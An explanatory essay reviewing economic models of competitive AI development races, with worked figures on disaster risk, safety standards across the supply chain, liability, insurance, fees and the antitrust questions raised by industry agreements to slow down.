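Much of this work goes back to a report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.3, its AI has a 30% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

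A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by going just below 0.2. It would do so, because a 20% chance of success is better than getting nothing if the leader succeeds. The leader is secure only at 0.3, where its rival would have to give up all precautions to overtake, and this means a 70% chance of disaster. If e were 0.5, the leader would be secure at a safety level of 0.6.

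The table applies the report's formulas to bitter rivals whose abilities range from 0 to 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own ability and ability matters far more for winning than cutting corners. If abilities range from 0 to 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

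Knowing more about the teams' abilities also raises the risk. A team that knows nothing about abilities settles on one level of care, but a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when enmity is low and ability matters little. In that case, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' abilities than for each to know only its own.

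### How many rivals are too many

In the 2013 model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that any player's can. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology, and disaster strikes everyone if the loosest one passes a limit that nobody knows in advance. If there is no disaster, the players compete for a prize, and looser restrictions improve the odds of winning it. Each player's payoff is

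(1 − F) × chance of winning × π − F

where F is the chance of disaster and π is the value of the prize compared with the harm of a disaster.

The loosest player sets F, so being more careful than a rival doesn't lower F and only reduces the careful player's own chance of winning. The careful player therefore loosens until it matches the others. Whether they can all stay at a given level depends on the player who values the prize most, since that player has the most to gain from loosening further.

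The next table uses Polborn's formula for players who value the prize at a tenth of the harm (π = 0.1). The columns differ in how much a small advantage matters. Being 10% looser than a rival raises a player's odds of beating it by a third in the first column and about 17-fold in the second.

| Players | Chance of disaster, small advantage matters little | Chance of disaster, small advantage nearly decides the contest |
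|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Two rivals are the worst case, because each extra player makes it less likely that a slight loosening will win the prize. But this assumes that the newcomers are no more reckless than the players already there. If one of the five valued the prize at half the harm instead of a tenth, the figure in the first column would rise from 4.5% to 18%. The table shows the best outcome the players can sustain, but it is always stable for everyone to be completely reckless too, because no player can reduce the risk by being careful alone.

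Polborn later co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. It studies firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk rises. This setup fits AI companies better in one respect, because a chip cannot train a stronger model and do safety research at the same time.

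When there are more than a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

The same critical number of firms determines whether giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner. With few firms they also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety, but with many firms they make it riskier. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly found that cheaper computing power improves safety only in some cases, depending on whether safety or performance gains more from extra computing. A government that subsidises or restricts chips without knowing which case it is in could therefore increase the danger. The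 paper on AGI also finds some merit in a cautious public AI project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can push firms to release AI too early, and that this is more likely when their systems are similar. Firms may instead wait too long, because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiments.

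### One careful company or a rule for all

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between one company slowing down and all of them slowing down. In Gan's model, three labs choose what share of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time, but the labs also spend longer with dangerous systems.

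| Who slows down | Research share of computing power | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab, almost completely | 35% at the other two | – | 57% |
| All three, by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, as far as suits them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, and it keeps the better odds of winning the market that speed brings. It accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes at least 8.3 points of accumulated risk (the sum of the monthly risks), while three labs deciding jointly would accept it for 0.25 points. Competition for the market accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. That 7.5 follows largely from an assumption, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power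 on research.

In this model, if one of three labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only when the market prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If it is worth less, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals would follow a company that could credibly commit to moving slowly. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 covers only general release, so in Gan's terms the company can still do as much research as before.

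On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not address speed. Gan estimates that raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if the labs did not respond by using 75% of their computing power for capability research instead of 50%. With a common limit on speed as well, Gan's estimate falls to about 4%.

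Companies might also slow down without government intervention. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can settle into a safe pace. In between, either outcome is possible, and much depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A public commitment or a modest rule might then be enough to get them to choose the safe pace.

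Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden abilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, knowledge is dangerous because teams choose their precautions once, so they can use information only to decide how many to skip. Firms that keep adjusting, as in the newer model, can also use it to detect a rival that speeds up. AI companies revise their plans constantly, so the newer model fits them better, which supports laws requiring them to disclose what their internal AI systems can do.

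Gan considers a more open case, in which every lab publishes its research findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace they would choose together. Real companies publish late and keep much of their work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### Where in the supply chain to put a standard

Many AI products pass through two companies. One creates a general model and another adapts it, for instance to answer patients' questions or handle travel bookings. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask which of the two a minimum standard should cover. The regulator moves first. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the creator does some safety work, and the adapter adds more. In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the final product, and the payoffs are

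creator's payoff = creator's share × final safety − (creator's safety work)²

adapter's payoff = adapter's share × final safety − (adapter's safety work)²

If the companies split the revenue equally, each earns 0.5 from another unit of safety. The cost of another unit rises as a company contributes more, and reaches 0.5 when the company has contributed 0.25 units. Each company stops there, so the product has a safety level of 0.50.

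Suppose the law requires the adapter to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly less than the market already provides. The creator can stop all safety work, because the adapter has to make up the difference or leave the market. The creator loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs.

| | No rule | Adapter must reach 0.49, equal split | Adapter must reach 0.49, new split | Creator must reach 0.50 and adapter 1.00 |
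|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's safety work | 0.25 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.50 |
| Safety of the product | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Creator's payoff | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.250 |
| Adapter's payoff | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.250 |

The "new split" column is the published example. The companies renegotiate after the rule, the creator takes 88% of the revenue, and the adapter earns nothing. The product is only 2% less safe than before, but the formulas allow a bigger loss of safety. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would cut it by almost a quarter. A minimum of 0.60 would make the product safer than it would be with no rule, though the creator would do hardly any of the work.

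Standards on both companies double the safety of the product and raise both payoffs by a third. The companies could not reach this result through an informal agreement. If the creator first raised safety to 0.50, the adapter would do best by stopping at 0.75 instead of 1.00, which would raise its own payoff to 0.313 and cut the creator's to 0.125. A binding rule assures each company that the other will do its share. This could explain why some companies ask for regulation that would cost them money.

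*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* examines a similar supply chain, in which one provider sells access to its model to several competing firms and accidents raise those firms' costs. The provider invests in safety before the firms do. A safer model earns it higher fees, but it may invest too little because the fees do not capture the whole benefit. Competition usually leads the downstream firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. A minimum standard at either level raises investment rather than backfiring, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

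The paper attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple cost formula and lack of competition between adapters. The paper covers only everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, and not catastrophes. A regulator should therefore check for backfiring, which it can do by comparing model builders' spending on safety before and after the rule. The risk is greatest when hospitals or banks that use AI face a low standard and the companies that build the models face none.

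| Model | What the players choose | Effect of more competition | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Precautions, once | Usually more dangerous | Less enmity and, usually, fewer teams |
| Polborn | How loosely to restrict the technology | Safer beyond two players | Restraining the most reckless player |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources for speed or safety | More dangerous | Fewer firms, credible commitments |
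| Gan | Share of computing power for research | More dangerous | A common limit on speed |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed, at every moment | Two firms only | Visible abilities, faster safety research |
| Laufer and colleagues | Safety work, in turn | Not in the simplest version | Standards on creator and adapter |
| *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* | Safety investment, in turn | Adapters invest more than maximises joint profit | A minimum standard at either level |

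### What the models leave out

Most of the race models assume the competitors are companies under one government. RAND, an American research institute, modelled the race between countries and concluded that their incentives are likely to keep favouring acceleration. A national rule cannot bind a foreign competitor, and in Polborn's model a single competitor with lax safety outside the rule would determine the risk for everyone. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, mutual restraint would be possible if both governments thought the danger high enough and could see what the other was doing.

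Armstrong's and Polborn's models also leave out data, and in Gan's the resource that grows is computing power, not data. A company with more users can collect more examples of how its systems fail, which might help it extend its lead or make them safer. If data mainly extend the lead, being first is worth more than it is in these models, and companies have more reason to hurry.

These models also assume that players agree on how dangerous the technology is, but AI companies plainly do not. In Polborn's numerical example, the players loosen their restrictions until they perceive a certain level of risk, which is 6.7% with two players. If they all underestimate the danger by a factor of three, the true risk is 20%. If only one underestimates it, that player behaves like the most reckless one and the others follow.

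Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. A common rule still helps a great deal, lowering the risk to 4%, but it removes 21 percentage points instead of 69. The 25% and 75% figures are both illustrative, and the 75% comes from a worked example by forecasters. Gan notes that AI researchers surveyed typically estimate 5% to 10%, though their estimates do not assume development at full speed. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, the model cannot explain why labs would spend half their computing power on research.

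### Liability, insurance and fees

Liability would make each developer count more of the harm it could do to others. Gan did not model liability, but one of the calculations gives a rough idea of its potential. If each lab counted all the danger its own research adds, instead of a third of it, it would cut research from 50% of its computing power to 3.1%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. A common rule would do much better, because under liability the labs would still compete for the market.

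A real court could not achieve that much. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and could cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. It can lose only a tenth of the harm, so it has the same weak incentive as builder B, and after the worst outcomes nobody could collect damages at all. Courts could partly correct for this by adding to the damages for smaller accidents of the same kind. If one such accident in a thousand would grow into the $5 trillion disaster, the developer would need to pay about $4.5 billion extra for each smaller accident to cover the $4.5 trillion it could not pay after the disaster.

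Who is legally liable may matter less for everyday errors. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, making the provider liable for accidents gives similar results to leaving the cost with its customers, because customers already pay less for an unsafe model.

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to inspect AI developers, as it did with boilers. But boiler insurers could set premiums using records of thousands of explosions, and insurers of advanced AI have no such record. They could still check some things directly, such as whether a developer's filters are switched on. An insurer that covered several developers would also have to allow for a flaw shared by their models, which could lead to claims from all of them at once.

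*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes charging labs for the danger in advance. A go-between would arrange for labs to share computing power and data, because direct deals are expensive to negotiate and verify. It would charge them a fee equal to the expected damage from the extra risk of catastrophe that their faster progress creates. If a deal added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $5 trillion disaster, the fee would be $5 billion. Labs that bypassed the go-between would lose access to later deals. Unlike damages, the fee does not depend on the company surviving the disaster. However, setting it requires an estimate of the added risk, which AI developers have no agreed way to measure.

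### Agreements between rivals

In Gan's model, a common limit on speed looks like the most effective measure, but companies that agree on one among themselves may break competition law. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly agreed the same day.

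Six days later, four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued the companies in federal court in California (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

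Amodei had foreseen the problem. He wrote that the government did not need to take part in the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

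One advantage of guidance over a waiver is that American officials already judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, so they could explain which safety agreements would pass. Gan suggests separating agreements about research speed and safety from agreements about prices or output. This distinction doesn't settle the hardest case, a deal to slow research, which delays better products even if nobody mentions prices. Gan's model has no prices or customer demand, so it cannot show whether subscribers would lose overall. They would get improvements later, but in the meantime companies could spend more computing power on serving them.

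An informal agreement may also achieve less than the plaintiffs fear. In Gan's model, each lab gains by speeding up again once the others have slowed, so a voluntary pledge would not hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a safe pace, but only if the danger is high enough, and secrecy makes this harder. Classification societies could agree on common tanker rules more easily because anyone could check a hull's steel against the drawings. For a similar check, AI companies would have to let someone inspect their computing use and internal models.

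The White House accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set safety standards, which lawyers have warned may itself raise antitrust concerns. A limit written into law would meet the plaintiffs' main objection and bind companies that never signed. Fudenberg and Koh note the critics' reply that intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. To reduce that risk, the limit could apply only above a high threshold of computing power, which would exempt small newcomers, and an outside body could monitor whether the large companies' prices rise after it takes effect.
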